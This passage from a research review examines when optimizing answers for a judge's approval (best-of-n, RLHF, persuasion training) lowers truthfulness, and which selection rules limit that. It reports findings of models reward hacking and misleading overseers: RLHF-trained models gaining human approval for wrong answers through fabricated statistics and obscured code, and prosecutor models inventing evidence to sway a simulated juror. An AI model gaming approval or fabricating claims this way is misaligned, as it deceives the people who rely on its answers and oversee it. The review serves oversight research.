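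Some of those six failures were large. With the reward models Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, best-of-32 was about 17 percentage points less accurate than a single random answer. The loss was 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B, so even a very large reward model can fail. In these three cases, any selection reduced accuracy. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one combination, with Eurus-RM-7B. It peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 points lower by n = 32, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 10.0.

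Gui and colleagues then tried to predict where a smaller n would give better accuracy on data they had set aside. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a harmful case above a harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. Checking the truth of the top-scoring answers gave 98%, and ordinary pairwise accuracy gave 97%. The spread of the top scores, without any information about which answers were true, gave 36%, with an uncertainty range that includes 50%. That spread mixes true and false answers together, so the result doesn't rule out that comparing their separate spreads would work better.

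A batch of 32 is too small to reveal a problem confined to the top one answer in a thousand, so the researchers also had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K. Four reward models scored the answers. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, as they normally are, no combination of reward model and dataset showed a statistically clear decline.

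One reward model, Tulu-3 8B, did show a decline on MATH-500 when it was given only the answers. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 6.0 points at n = 256. The top 1% of answers were correct 3.1 points less often than average, whereas with the questions included they had been correct 5.4 points more often. The researchers concluded that the change in format may have contributed to the failure, because the clear decline disappeared when they kept the usual layout and masked the question. The decline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Tulu was rewarding answers that sounded good but didn't fit the question.

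Hsu and colleagues found declines more often. The rise and fall they reported for best-of-n comes from 36 combinations of models and question sets, with a pool of 4,096 answers to each question. Not all of their curves of accuracy against approval score show the decline. On multiple-choice questions, for example, one 3-billion-parameter reward model kept working well with answers from Llama-3-3B.

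These averages fell, while those of Yano and colleagues rose, even though Hsu and colleagues stopped at 1,024 answers. One likely reason is that Hsu and colleagues included older and smaller reward models, such as a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 2023, while Yano and colleagues chose theirs from the top of a recent ranking. The base models and questions also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

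Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on the hardest questions falls. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) notes that on harder questions the base model gives fewer correct answers and the reward model is less likely to tell them apart from incorrect ones. In practice, the share of true answers and their average advantage may shrink together, although the simple model treats them as separate quantities. A developer who checks only the overall average could then choose an n that helps on easy questions, where a single answer was usually right anyway, but lowers accuracy on the questions where selection is most needed.

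### The shape of the upper tail

Other measurements don't separate the scores of true answers from those of false ones. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, used two partial solutions to a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. A small Llama model completed each one 5,000 times, and a Skywork reward model scored the completions. The bulk of the scores was often lopsided, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Li and colleagues report similar tails for other prompts and models, which agrees with the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found.

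Knowing that the upper tail of all the scores together is normal gives us little information about which answers are in it, because the tail looks normal whether the true or the false answers have the larger spread. The measurement by Li and colleagues is therefore useful for its intended purpose, predicting how high the best score will be at a larger n, but we can't use it to determine whether the answer with that score is true.

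Hsu and colleagues found heavy tails for some questions, but this does not contradict the light tails in the other measurements, because they used "heavy" in a different sense. They rescaled scores to lie between 0 and 1, and called a tail heavy when many answers scored close to 1. These scores cannot exceed 1, so the tail is not heavy in the sense used for power-law scores, where rare answers can score far above all the rest.

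Measuring the shape of a tail also takes a lot of data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes the standard method, which fits a curve with a shape parameter ξ to the scores above a high threshold. ξ is positive for a heavy tail, zero for an exponential one and negative for a tail with a fixed end. The standard error of the estimate is about (1+ξ)/√m, where m is the number of scores above the threshold. To tell an exponential tail from a slightly heavy one with ξ = 0.1, a researcher needs roughly 400 such scores. If the tail is the top 5% of answers, that requires about 8,000 answers to a single question. Comparing true and false answers requires a sample that large for each group, and true answers to hard questions may be too rare to provide one.

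### Checkable questions and human judges

Nearly all of these measurements concern mathematics, science, code and multiple-choice questions, because researchers need to know which answers are true. On these tasks, a reward model can also sometimes detect an error by following the reasoning. On a disputed historical or medical claim, it may have to rely more on how an answer sounds, and the upper tail of the scores could then be quite different. Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work.

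Hsu and colleagues did include one set of open-ended requests, the 805 prompts in the AlpacaFarm test. The quality of best-of-n answers again rose and then fell as n increased. But a second reward model, itself trained on human preferences, scored that quality, so the result shows where two reward models disagree, not whether the answers were true.

Many of the false answers also came from weak models. Pythia-12B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct make many obvious mistakes, which probably lengthens the lower tail of the false scores. Iyengar's comparison of programming models suggested that a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to catch. False answers from such a model might vary less in score and still be more dangerous, because fewer would be obviously bad.

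The largest gap is that no person scored any of these answers. Reward models imitate human choices but make their own mistakes, so a falsehood that a reward model scores highly may not convince a person, and vice versa. Repeating the study with people would be expensive, because even 1,000 rated answers to one question would include only ten in the top 1%. Individual judges also disagree, which adds variance to the scores of both true and false answers. Researchers would need several ratings of each answer to distinguish a falsehood that most people find convincing from one that happened to get a generous judge.

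## What happens when answers are optimized to persuade a judge?

In several experiments, people judged answers or arguments that researchers had optimized for persuasion. The researchers used a model's scores to guide the optimization, so the human judges saw only the final versions. Other experiments used only language models as judges, which made it practical to vary the selection strength.

### How true and false arguments do without selection

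*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from conversations in which nobody selected the arguments. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Most discussed the questions with a chat partner, either the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by being persuasive. The partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful.

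Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. With human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%.

Claude's 43-point gap overstates how much truth helps an argument, because many quiz takers would have known the right answer without advice. Quiz takers were correct 88.6% of the time after truthful advice and 54.3% after deceptive advice. If they would have been correct about 71% of the time without advice, both kinds of advice changed equally many answers.

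Claude's lead over the human persuaders was 10.3 percentage points for wrong answers but only 3.5 for right ones, partly because the humans' 85% success rate with right answers left little room to improve. Comparing odds reduces this problem. Claude's odds of success were 1.5 times the humans' for wrong answers and 1.4 times for right ones, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

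People also differed more in how they responded to deceptive advice than to truthful advice. The standard deviation across quiz takers was 31.7 points for deceptive advice and 16.1 for truthful advice. Each person heard only about five arguments of each kind, so chance alone would produce standard deviations of roughly 22 and 14 points. The variation beyond chance suggests that some people are much easier to mislead than others. We can't tell from these figures whether false answers to the same question vary more than true ones in how convincing they are.

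### Choosing the most persuasive reply

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) applied best-of-n to live conversations. Its three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

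The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive.

KL divergence accumulates when replies are selected at every turn. Picking the best of 12 replies adds up to about 1.6 nats, and conversations lasted seven turns on average. If each turn included one selected reply, the total would be about 11 nats, as much as picking the best of roughly 160,000 whole conversations.

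With two open Llama models, selection raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. For the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, the persuasive effect rose from about 6 to about 9 points. A language model with web search rated the accuracy of the claims, and its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

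Selection had a smaller effect on models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively, adding 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose from.

Accuracy may have fallen because persuasive replies contained more claims, and some of the extra claims were wrong. Selection added about 1.15 checkable claims per conversation for the Llama models. Across instructions that told models to use different styles of argument, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion.

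The researchers also tested whether false claims persuade because they are false. Telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 points but made it no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. Participants apparently responded to how much information they got and seldom penalized errors.

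Training on persuasive material did not always reduce accuracy. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points and had no significant effect on persuasion.

Accuracy falls much more when someone optimizes the whole set-up. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effects of the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, personalization and training. Such a system would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

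These figures all measure the accuracy of the claims in an argument. A political opinion can't be scored as true or false, so the experiments can't show whether a true answer would have beaten a false one. They also compare only two selection strengths, one reply against 12 or 20, so the modest average loss at n = 12 doesn't establish what would happen at n = 1,000.

Optimizing a model for persuasion can also fail to make it more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people in the US read texts on ten political issues. Training a small Llama model on persuasive arguments made its texts 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive. Training it further on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added only 0.03, which was not significant. The researchers did not measure accuracy.

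### Arguing for an assigned answer

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Each question had a known right answer and a tempting wrong one. In a debate, two language models that could read the story argued for opposite answers. In a consultation, a single adviser argued for one assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

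The researchers made the arguments more persuasive with best-of-n. GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, picked the version it considered most convincing.

Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultation and 60% with no help. They saw only arguments selected with n = 16, so their accuracy can't show whether selection helped or hurt, though these results are often cited as evidence about persuasion. GPT-4-Turbo was both the judge and the selector in the comparison between different values of n.

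More persuasive debaters made that judge more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made it less accurate. The gain in debates also appeared with other language models as judges. The strongest debater stopped becoming more persuasive beyond n = 16, but the researchers also made the candidates more random at n = 32, which may have lowered their quality.

Debate resembles the contest between two maxima described earlier, except that each side has exactly n arguments. The best argument for the truth competes against the best one for the falsehood. In the worked example with an average edge of 0.3, the true side wins about 58% of contests between single arguments, whichever false spread we use. If both sides pick the best of 16, the true side wins about 66% when the spreads are equal, 57% when the false spread is 1.1 and 48% when it is 1.2. The rise that Khan and colleagues measured therefore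 suggests that arguments for false answers did not vary much more than arguments for true ones for this judge. The comparison is loose because debaters also respond to each other.

The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quote that matched the text. This probably helped the judge reach the true answer, because a persuasive falsehood is harder to write when the judge can see which evidence is real. Removing quotes made the judge less accurate in both debates and consultations, while allowing only quotes made it more accurate.

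Khan and colleagues found that selection helped lone advisers more when they argued for wrong answers than when they argued for correct ones. They suggest that language models are already good at defending correct answers after their usual training, so selection has more to improve when the assigned answer is wrong.

Accuracy in consultations can fall even if selection makes both true and false answers more persuasive. Suppose selection raises the judge's acceptance rate from 80% to 90% for true answers and from 40% to 60% for false ones. The judge's accuracy, averaged over equal numbers of true and false answers, drops from 70% to 65%, and the ratio of the acceptance rates drops from 2 to 1.5. If one answer in ten were true, the share of accepted answers that are true would fall from 18% to 14%.

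*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and language models of equal or lower ability served as judges. Best-of-n had little effect on the judges' accuracy. The effect that Khan and colleagues found may therefore depend on reading questions where one side can quote a hidden text, or on the models used.

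Kenton and colleagues also had the lone adviser argue for the answer it would choose itself. Judges were equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. If they were also equally convinced by right and wrong answers to the same question, selecting the answer they most approved of would not improve accuracy. But the study compared questions the adviser got right with questions it got wrong, so it doesn't test this directly.

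### Selecting solutions by a judge's verdict

In the studies by Khan and Kenton, accuracy meant how often the judge picked the right side. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment measured how often the solution a judge favors most is correct as n grows from 1 to 20, which is closer to our question.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The main analysis used problems that Claude solved less than 60% of the time.

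Selecting by the judge's estimate alone raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, the judge rated the selected solutions increasingly highly, but fewer of them were correct. The researchers also report signs that selection exploited the judge's errors on the proofs.

On the programming problems, selecting the judge's favorite solutions improved accuracy once the judge also read another model's critique of each solution. Letting the model that wrote the solution reply to the critique raised accuracy further, but on the proofs, the reply lowered accuracy. Using the best of ten critiques instead of a typical one made no significant difference in any of the three domains.

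This experiment gives direct evidence about the upper tail, but from only a few solutions. At n = 20, best-of-n returns one of the three top-ranked solutions in a pool of 50 about 71% of the time. With ten programming problems, about 30 solutions largely determine the result. Larger pools would have been expensive, since a full debate with critiques and replies already took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per problem.

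The researchers repeated the comparison on 30 problems chosen at random from those Claude sometimes solved, and found the same general pattern. They also tried giving Claude extra room to think in place of the critique and reply, which did not match the gains from debate on programming and puzzles but did better than debate on the proofs.

### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with human judges. It compared a model's answers before and after training on two tasks.

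One task used the same kind of story questions as the debates, each with a right answer and a tempting wrong one. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters had to choose an answer and argue for it. The researchers trained it once with a general reward model based on people's choices between chatbot answers, and once with a reward model based on people's judgments of arguments about these stories. Thirty-five people then judged the answers. Unlike the judges in the debates, they had the passage in front of them, but they had only three minutes per question, enough to read about a fifth of a typical passage at 250 words a minute.

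The other task was writing short programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it. A pilot study had found that such judges usually try two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the data set. This reward agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with each other.

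Training made people approve of more answers in all three cases, but it hardly changed how many answers were correct. The table shows how often people approved of wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Rise in overall approval | Part of that rise from wrong answers |
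|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points | About 8.4 points |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points | About 10.8 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points | About 14.4 points |

We can calculate the last column from the approval rate and the judges' overall error rate, assuming that correctness stayed the same. Adding the two rates counts each wrong but approved answer twice and each correct answer once. For stories with the general reward model, the sum rose by 16.8 points, so the share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by half of that, 8.4 points.

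By this calculation, nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers, so approval became weaker evidence that an answer was true. With the task-specific reward model, approval of wrong answers rose by more than total approval, which means that people approved fewer correct answers than before.

Before training, the arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and some of the made-up evidence was irrelevant. After training, the arguments were more coherent, and the made-up evidence included convincing statistics. Incorrect programs became harder to read and more often passed every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model got more answers right and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

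### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found problems in the original paper's code that the paper did not mention. The training program cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story.

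Training could not reward truth directly, because the reward model had never seen the story and could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The model could not read the relevant passage, so it could only guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to pick the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, step-by-step reasoning, and a newer Llama model that could handle full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with shortened stories and a reward model without the story, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall, so the slight decline in the original set-up may also have depended on the older model or other details.

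In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that many developers shorten inputs in this way. They deliberately hid the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. That situation is reasonable to study, but it differs from ordinary training in which the model has the information it needs.

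The criticism therefore weakens the claim that standard training makes models misleading, but a narrower conclusion still holds. If approval carries almost no information about truth, and the model can't find the truth anyway, training for approval can produce wrong answers that people find more convincing. In the terms of the earlier model, true answers probably had an average edge close to zero before training began.

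Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would wrongly approve of the corrected model's answers. They also did not rerun the programming task. The original run cut about a third of the problem descriptions short, which is a smaller flaw, and its reward did depend partly on whether the code worked. The programming result may therefore hold up better, but it relied on only ten judges and needs repeating.

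Wen and colleagues compared averages at a single training strength, so their results can't show whether weaker training would have raised accuracy, or whether the most convincing answers were false more often than the rest.

### Training to convince a simulated juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tracked truthfulness during training. They used 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey court, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small language model played the prosecutor and sent three messages to a larger model playing a juror. The reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's estimated probability of conviction.

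The clearest results come from a skeptical juror who initially put the probability of guilt at 10%. Before training, a prosecutor model with 4 billion parameters raised the juror's estimate to 59% on average. After 100 training steps, the estimate reached 96%. Over the same period, claims with no basis in the evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six.

The same models also made up more information on tasks outside their training, when they had to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to change their diet.

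Wei and colleagues labeled the persuasion strategies in 8,800 conversations and compared their use with the juror's final belief, adjusting for the case, the model and the instructions. False information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change its mind were among the strategies most closely linked to a high final belief, but logical argument was also linked to a higher belief. The reward did not distinguish between these strategies, so training could favor whichever effective one was easiest to find.

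These links are correlations, and they hold for a simulated juror. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment with people, telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. The tasks differ, so we can't say whether people resist fabrication better or whether invented evidence matters more in a criminal case. The same version of Qwen served as the simulated juror and, in a separate step, as the auditor that identified the fabricated claims. A model that can find such claims when asked may still reward them when its task is to reach a verdict.

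The prosecutor models became worse at recognizing fabrications as training went on, even though the later fabrications were easier to spot, so some of the false claims may have been mistakes rather than deliberate lies. When Wei and colleagues trained the models to detect fabricated claims, detection became nearly perfect, but the models used dishonest strategies about as often as before.

Subtracting a penalty for each dishonest strategy worked better. After 200 steps, the penalty had cut the number of these strategies by more than half. The models' persuasiveness also increased less than it had without the penalty. Strategies that distorted the facts were harder to remove than coercive ones.

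The prosecutor always argued for conviction, whether or not the defendant was guilty. As with the political conversations, the experiment measures the truth of the supporting claims, not the conclusion. It also reports averages over trials. It shows how those averages change with the amount of training, but only for a simulated judge.

### The measurement that is missing

None of these studies plots how often the answer people approve of most is true against the number of candidates, but each best-of-n experiment has some of what such a plot requires.

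| Experiment | Who or what scored the candidates | Values of n | What the researchers checked for truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A model trained on people's changes of opinion | 1, and 12 or 20 | Claims within the replies |
| Khan and colleagues | A language model | 1 to 32 | The side that a language-model judge chose |
| Arcadia Alignment | A language model | 1 to 20 | The selected solution |

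An experiment with human scores would be large but feasible. Researchers could collect 100 answers to each question, have ten people rate every answer, and calculate the accuracy of best-of-n from the average ratings. This would take 1,000 ratings per question, so as many ratings as the 56,283 conversations Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model would cover about 56 questions. With 100 answers per question, researchers could estimate accuracy for n up to perhaps 20, which is enough to detect a large difference in spread between true and false answers. In the worked example, accuracy returns to its starting point by about n = 20 if the spread for false answers is 1.2, but would still appear to improve steadily if it is 1.05.

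## Which selection rules preserve the average advantage?

Developers usually don't know whether the most-approved answers are mostly true, but they can choose a rule that depends less on those answers. Each rule below works only under some assumption about the scores, answers or judges.

### Stopping before the crossover

The simplest change is to draw fewer answers, but someone has to choose n without knowing which answers are true. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that chooses n separately for each question. Once the system has scored at least 32 answers, it fits two normal curves to the unlabelled scores and treats the curve with the higher mean as the true answers. If the other curve has the larger spread, the system computes the crossover n* from the fitted means and spreads and stops when it has drawn that many answers. Otherwise it continues to the planned limit.

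The table compares this rule with ordinary best-of-n, with a limit of 8,192 answers. Yano and colleagues chose the falling cases because accuracy fell in them as n grew.

| Reward model | All cases, no stopping | All cases, early stopping | Falling cases, no stopping | Falling cases, early stopping | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
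| Skywork Qwen-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen AI's RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The improvement in the cases where accuracy was falling is weak evidence for the rule, because stopping at 4,096 answers instead of 8,192 raised accuracy from 2.9% to 9.4% even in the earlier calculation for worthless scores. The columns for all cases are a fairer test, and they show almost no change in accuracy for three of the four reward models, while the system drew a fifth to a third fewer answers. Where accuracy was still rising, stopping early could not improve it and sometimes lowered it slightly.

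Yano and colleagues also compared their rule with five versions of an earlier stopping rule. With an average of 32 answers per question, all six were about 32% accurate. At 1,024 answers, their rule reached 33.9% and the best of the other five reached 32.2%.

The rule can fail when false answers have the higher mean, because it then treats them as the true ones. If the true answers have the larger spread, the rule stops before accuracy would eventually have recovered. This happened in 1.4% of cases. Stopping only when the fitted means differ by at least one point reduces that to 0.4%, but the rule then also misses about a fifth of the cases where stopping should help. If false answers have both the higher mean and the larger spread, as in 9.7% of cases, the rule never stops and accuracy keeps falling.

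A small average edge also makes true and false answers hard to separate by score. In the worked example with an edge of 0.3 and a false spread of 1.1, the two groups overlap so much that their combined scores look like a single normal curve. The skewness is only −0.04, which would take about 15,000 scored answers to detect. The two fitted curves would then mostly reflect chance or some other difference between the answers, such as their length. The rule is therefore best suited to questions where true and false answers already have clearly different scores.

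### Choosing at random from the top answers

Another rule, *quantilization*, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of the base model's answers. In the earlier example with ten answers, the two highest-scoring answers were false and the next five were true. Picking at random from the top seven returns a true answer 71% of the time, whereas best-of-n did so at most 55% of the time. But the fraction matters, because picking from the top two always returns a false answer.

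Best-of-n chooses at random from the top answers, with the runner-up's score in each batch as the cutoff. Given that score, the winner is a random draw from the base model's answers that score higher, weighted by how often the base model gives them. The accuracy of best-of-n is therefore an average of the accuracies at these varying cutoffs, so it can't be higher than the accuracy at the best fixed cutoff, whatever the distributions of the scores.

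Rejection sampling draws answers until one passes a fixed threshold. If a fraction q of answers pass, it needs 1/q draws on average. Dorner and colleagues proved that when the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws. The difference in accuracy disappears as the number of draws grows, because both methods approach the same limit.

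With 100 draws, a fixed cutoff can pass the top 1% of answers, while the runner-up in a batch of 100 has about 2% of answers above it on average. Rejection sampling is therefore about twice as selective for the same number of draws. This helps if higher scores are better evidence of truth, but hurts if the very highest-scoring answers are mostly false. The table shows both effects in the worked example, where half of the base model's answers are true.

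| Spread of false scores | Average number of draws | True share, best-of-n | True share, rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7 | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| 1.0 | 100 | 68.0% | 69.1% |
| 1.1 | 7 | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| 1.1 | 100 | 54.9% | 54.3% |

With a false spread of 1.1, the best cutoff passes about one answer in seven and gives the 57.2% in the table. Best-of-n peaks at about 56.9%, so the best cutoff improves on it by only about 0.3 percentage points.

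Dorner and colleagues found the same pattern on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets. Rejection sampling was more accurate with few draws, and best-of-n caught up as the number of draws grew. They limited rejection sampling to 25 draws and counted a question as wrong if no answer passed.

Rejection sampling is less convenient because the number of draws each question needs is unpredictable. This makes the compute per question unpredictable too, and the draws hard to run in parallel. A threshold that passes a tenth of the answers to one question may pass none of the answers to a harder one.

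Choosing at random from the most-approved fraction q of answers makes any given answer at most 1/q times as likely as it is in the base model. Suppose one in 10,000 of the base model's answers is false but gets more approval than all the rest. Choosing from the top tenth would return such an answer to at most one question in 1,000 on average. Best-of-10 has the same limit because it also makes any answer at most ten times as likely. Best-of-10,000 would return such an answer 63% of the time.

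### Weights that rise in a straight line

A KL penalty leads to exponential weights, which let a few extreme scores outweigh everything else. According to Hsu and colleagues, Audrey Huang and colleagues considered the KL penalty too weak to prevent this, so they proposed a *chi-squared penalty* instead. The chi-squared divergence squares the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averages the result over the base model's answers, and subtracts one. Squaring makes the penalty for large increases in probability much greater.

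Let λ be the weight of this penalty and m the base model's average approval score. As long as the formula gives no answer a negative probability, the ideal model is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\left(1+\frac{r(y)-m}{2\lambda}\right)$$

The adjustment is now a straight line in the score. Adding up the new probabilities of all true answers gives a change in the true share of exactly

$$S-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,\delta}{2\lambda}$$

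The spreads do not appear in this formula. With a KL penalty, a similar formula held only for weak training. This one is exact, so any positive average advantage for true answers raises their share, even if the highest scores all belong to false answers.

The guarantee ends when the penalty becomes so light that the lowest-scoring answers reach zero probability. This limits the guaranteed gain to p(1−p)δ divided by the gap between the average and lowest scores. In the example with ten answers, the average is 5.7 and the lowest score is 3.0, so the true share can rise from 50% to 55.6%. If the penalty is lightened further until only answers scoring above 6 keep any probability, the true share drops to 17%. In the worked example with an average edge of 0.3, a lowest score four points below the average would limit the guaranteed gain to 1.9 percentage points.

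Hsu and colleagues tested a version of this rule that draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to 1 + r/λ, where r is the answer's score, from 0 to 1. However small λ is, an answer scoring 1 is never more than twice as likely to be picked as one scoring 0.5. In their experiments, accuracy did not decline as it did with best-of-n and exponential weights, but it leveled off early, so the rule gained less where the reward model was reliable.

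Their own method, *Best-of-Tails*, chooses between these two kinds of weight for each question. An answer's weight is

$$\left(1+(\alpha-1)\frac{r}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

This is linear in the score when α = 2 and approaches the exponential as α approaches 1. With λ = 0.1, a score of 1 gets 1.8 times the weight of a score of 0.5 when α = 2, 2.9 times when α = 1.5, and 148 times with exponential weights.

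The system sets α according to how closely the top √n scores cluster near the maximum. If many answers score close to 1, it moves α toward 2, because a high score is then weaker evidence of quality, and strongly favoring the highest scores risks selecting answers that the reward model overrates. If high scores are rare, it moves α toward 1 so that an excellent answer has a good chance of being selected.

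In the tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, Best-of-Tails was generally more accurate than the straight-line rule and did not decline as best-of-n did. With some combinations of models, it only matched the better of those two rules. Hsu and colleagues note that the tail estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers and the formula for α is a heuristic.

The method never checks whether the high-scoring answers are true. Exponential weights help to find a rare, excellent true answer, but they help just as much to find an equally rare false answer that is very persuasive, because the scores look the same.

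### Returning the answer that wins most often

Mathematics and multiple-choice questions have short final answers, so a system can count how many solutions agree. *Majority of the Bests* combines this counting with the scores. The system repeatedly draws a smaller batch of m solutions, with repeats allowed, from a pool of n scored solutions and records the final answer of the batch's highest-scoring solution. It then returns the answer it recorded most often, without needing new solutions or scores.

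The batches have to be much smaller than the pool. If m equals n, the top-scoring solution appears in about 63% of the batches and wins all of those, so the result matches ordinary best-of-n. The researchers either set m = √n or chose m automatically, with similar results. With 100 solutions and batches of ten, the top-scoring solution wins only 9.6% of the batches. A single persuasive wrong solution therefore can't win unless other high-scoring solutions reach the same final answer, or each competing answer wins even fewer batches.

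The researchers tested three base models and two reward models on five sets of questions, with 128 solutions per question. The method did better than best-of-n in 25 of the 30 combinations. On MATH-500, the gains ranged from 2.5 to 11.4 percentage points, and accuracy averaged 63.2% over the six pairs of base and reward models, compared with 56.7% for best-of-n. Returning the most common final answer without using the scores gave 60.0%, so about half of the average gain came from counting answers alone.

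This method only requires the true answer to win more often than any single false answer, even if the false answers together win more often. Suppose the true answer wins 40% of the batches and ten different false answers win 6% each. With enough solutions, the method almost always returns the true answer, whereas best-of-m would return it only 40% of the time. But if one false answer wins 45% of the batches, the method almost always returns that answer, and accuracy falls from 40% to nearly zero.

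The method also does worse when true answers are rare but the reward model reliably gives them high scores. A batch of ten may then contain no true answer, even if the highest-scoring answer in the full pool is true.

*Best-of-Majority* (Di et al., 2026) combines frequency and scores differently, keeping only the answers that appear often and then selecting among them by score. Di et al. proved that, unlike best-of-n and majority voting, this rule does not perform worse as n grows. It also did better than both on mathematics problems.

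Agreement among answers is less useful for many questions where people judge an answer by how convincing it sounds. Two true explanations of a historical event may share no final answer that a program could match. On questions with a popular misconception, false answers may agree more often than true ones.

### Asking more judges

Averaging several judges' verdicts removes mistakes that only some of them make, but if most judges find the same wrong answer convincing, a majority vote will accept it more often than a single judge would. This is how nine calls to language-model judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers on MATH-500, as described earlier.

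With many candidates, voting helps if and only if it meets Iyengar's condition from earlier, which is that it raises the ratio of the true answers' acceptance rate to the false answers' rate. Suppose that 90% of judges accept each true answer, 70% accept each persuasive false answer, and 10% accept each of the other false answers. If 40% of the false answers are persuasive, a single judge accepts on average 90% of true answers and 34% of false ones, a ratio of 2.65. A majority of a very large panel accepts all the true answers, but it also accepts all the persuasive false ones, which are 40% of the false answers, so the ratio falls to 2.5. If only 45% of judges accepted each persuasive false answer, the same panel would reject them all.

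Iyengar also checked the condition separately for each question. On 61% of MATH-500 questions, nine calls lowered the accuracy that selection could reach, although the average over all questions hardly changed. Nine calls raised that accuracy on 86% of the science questions in GPQA.

Extra judging also leaves less of the budget for generating answers. When each judge call used as much of the budget as a candidate answer, always using nine calls scored 1.7 percentage points lower on MATH-500 and 3.8 lower on GPQA than the best use of the same budget. Always using one call scored 0.1 and 2.6 points lower, respectively.

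Combining many judges into one finely graded score doesn't remove the problem either. Iyengar tested the combined score from Weaver, a system that pools many imperfect judges and reward models. Returning the answer with the highest combined score gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% from choosing among answers the judges accepted. On GPQA it gave about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call.

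### Why more accurate ratings can bring the decline forward

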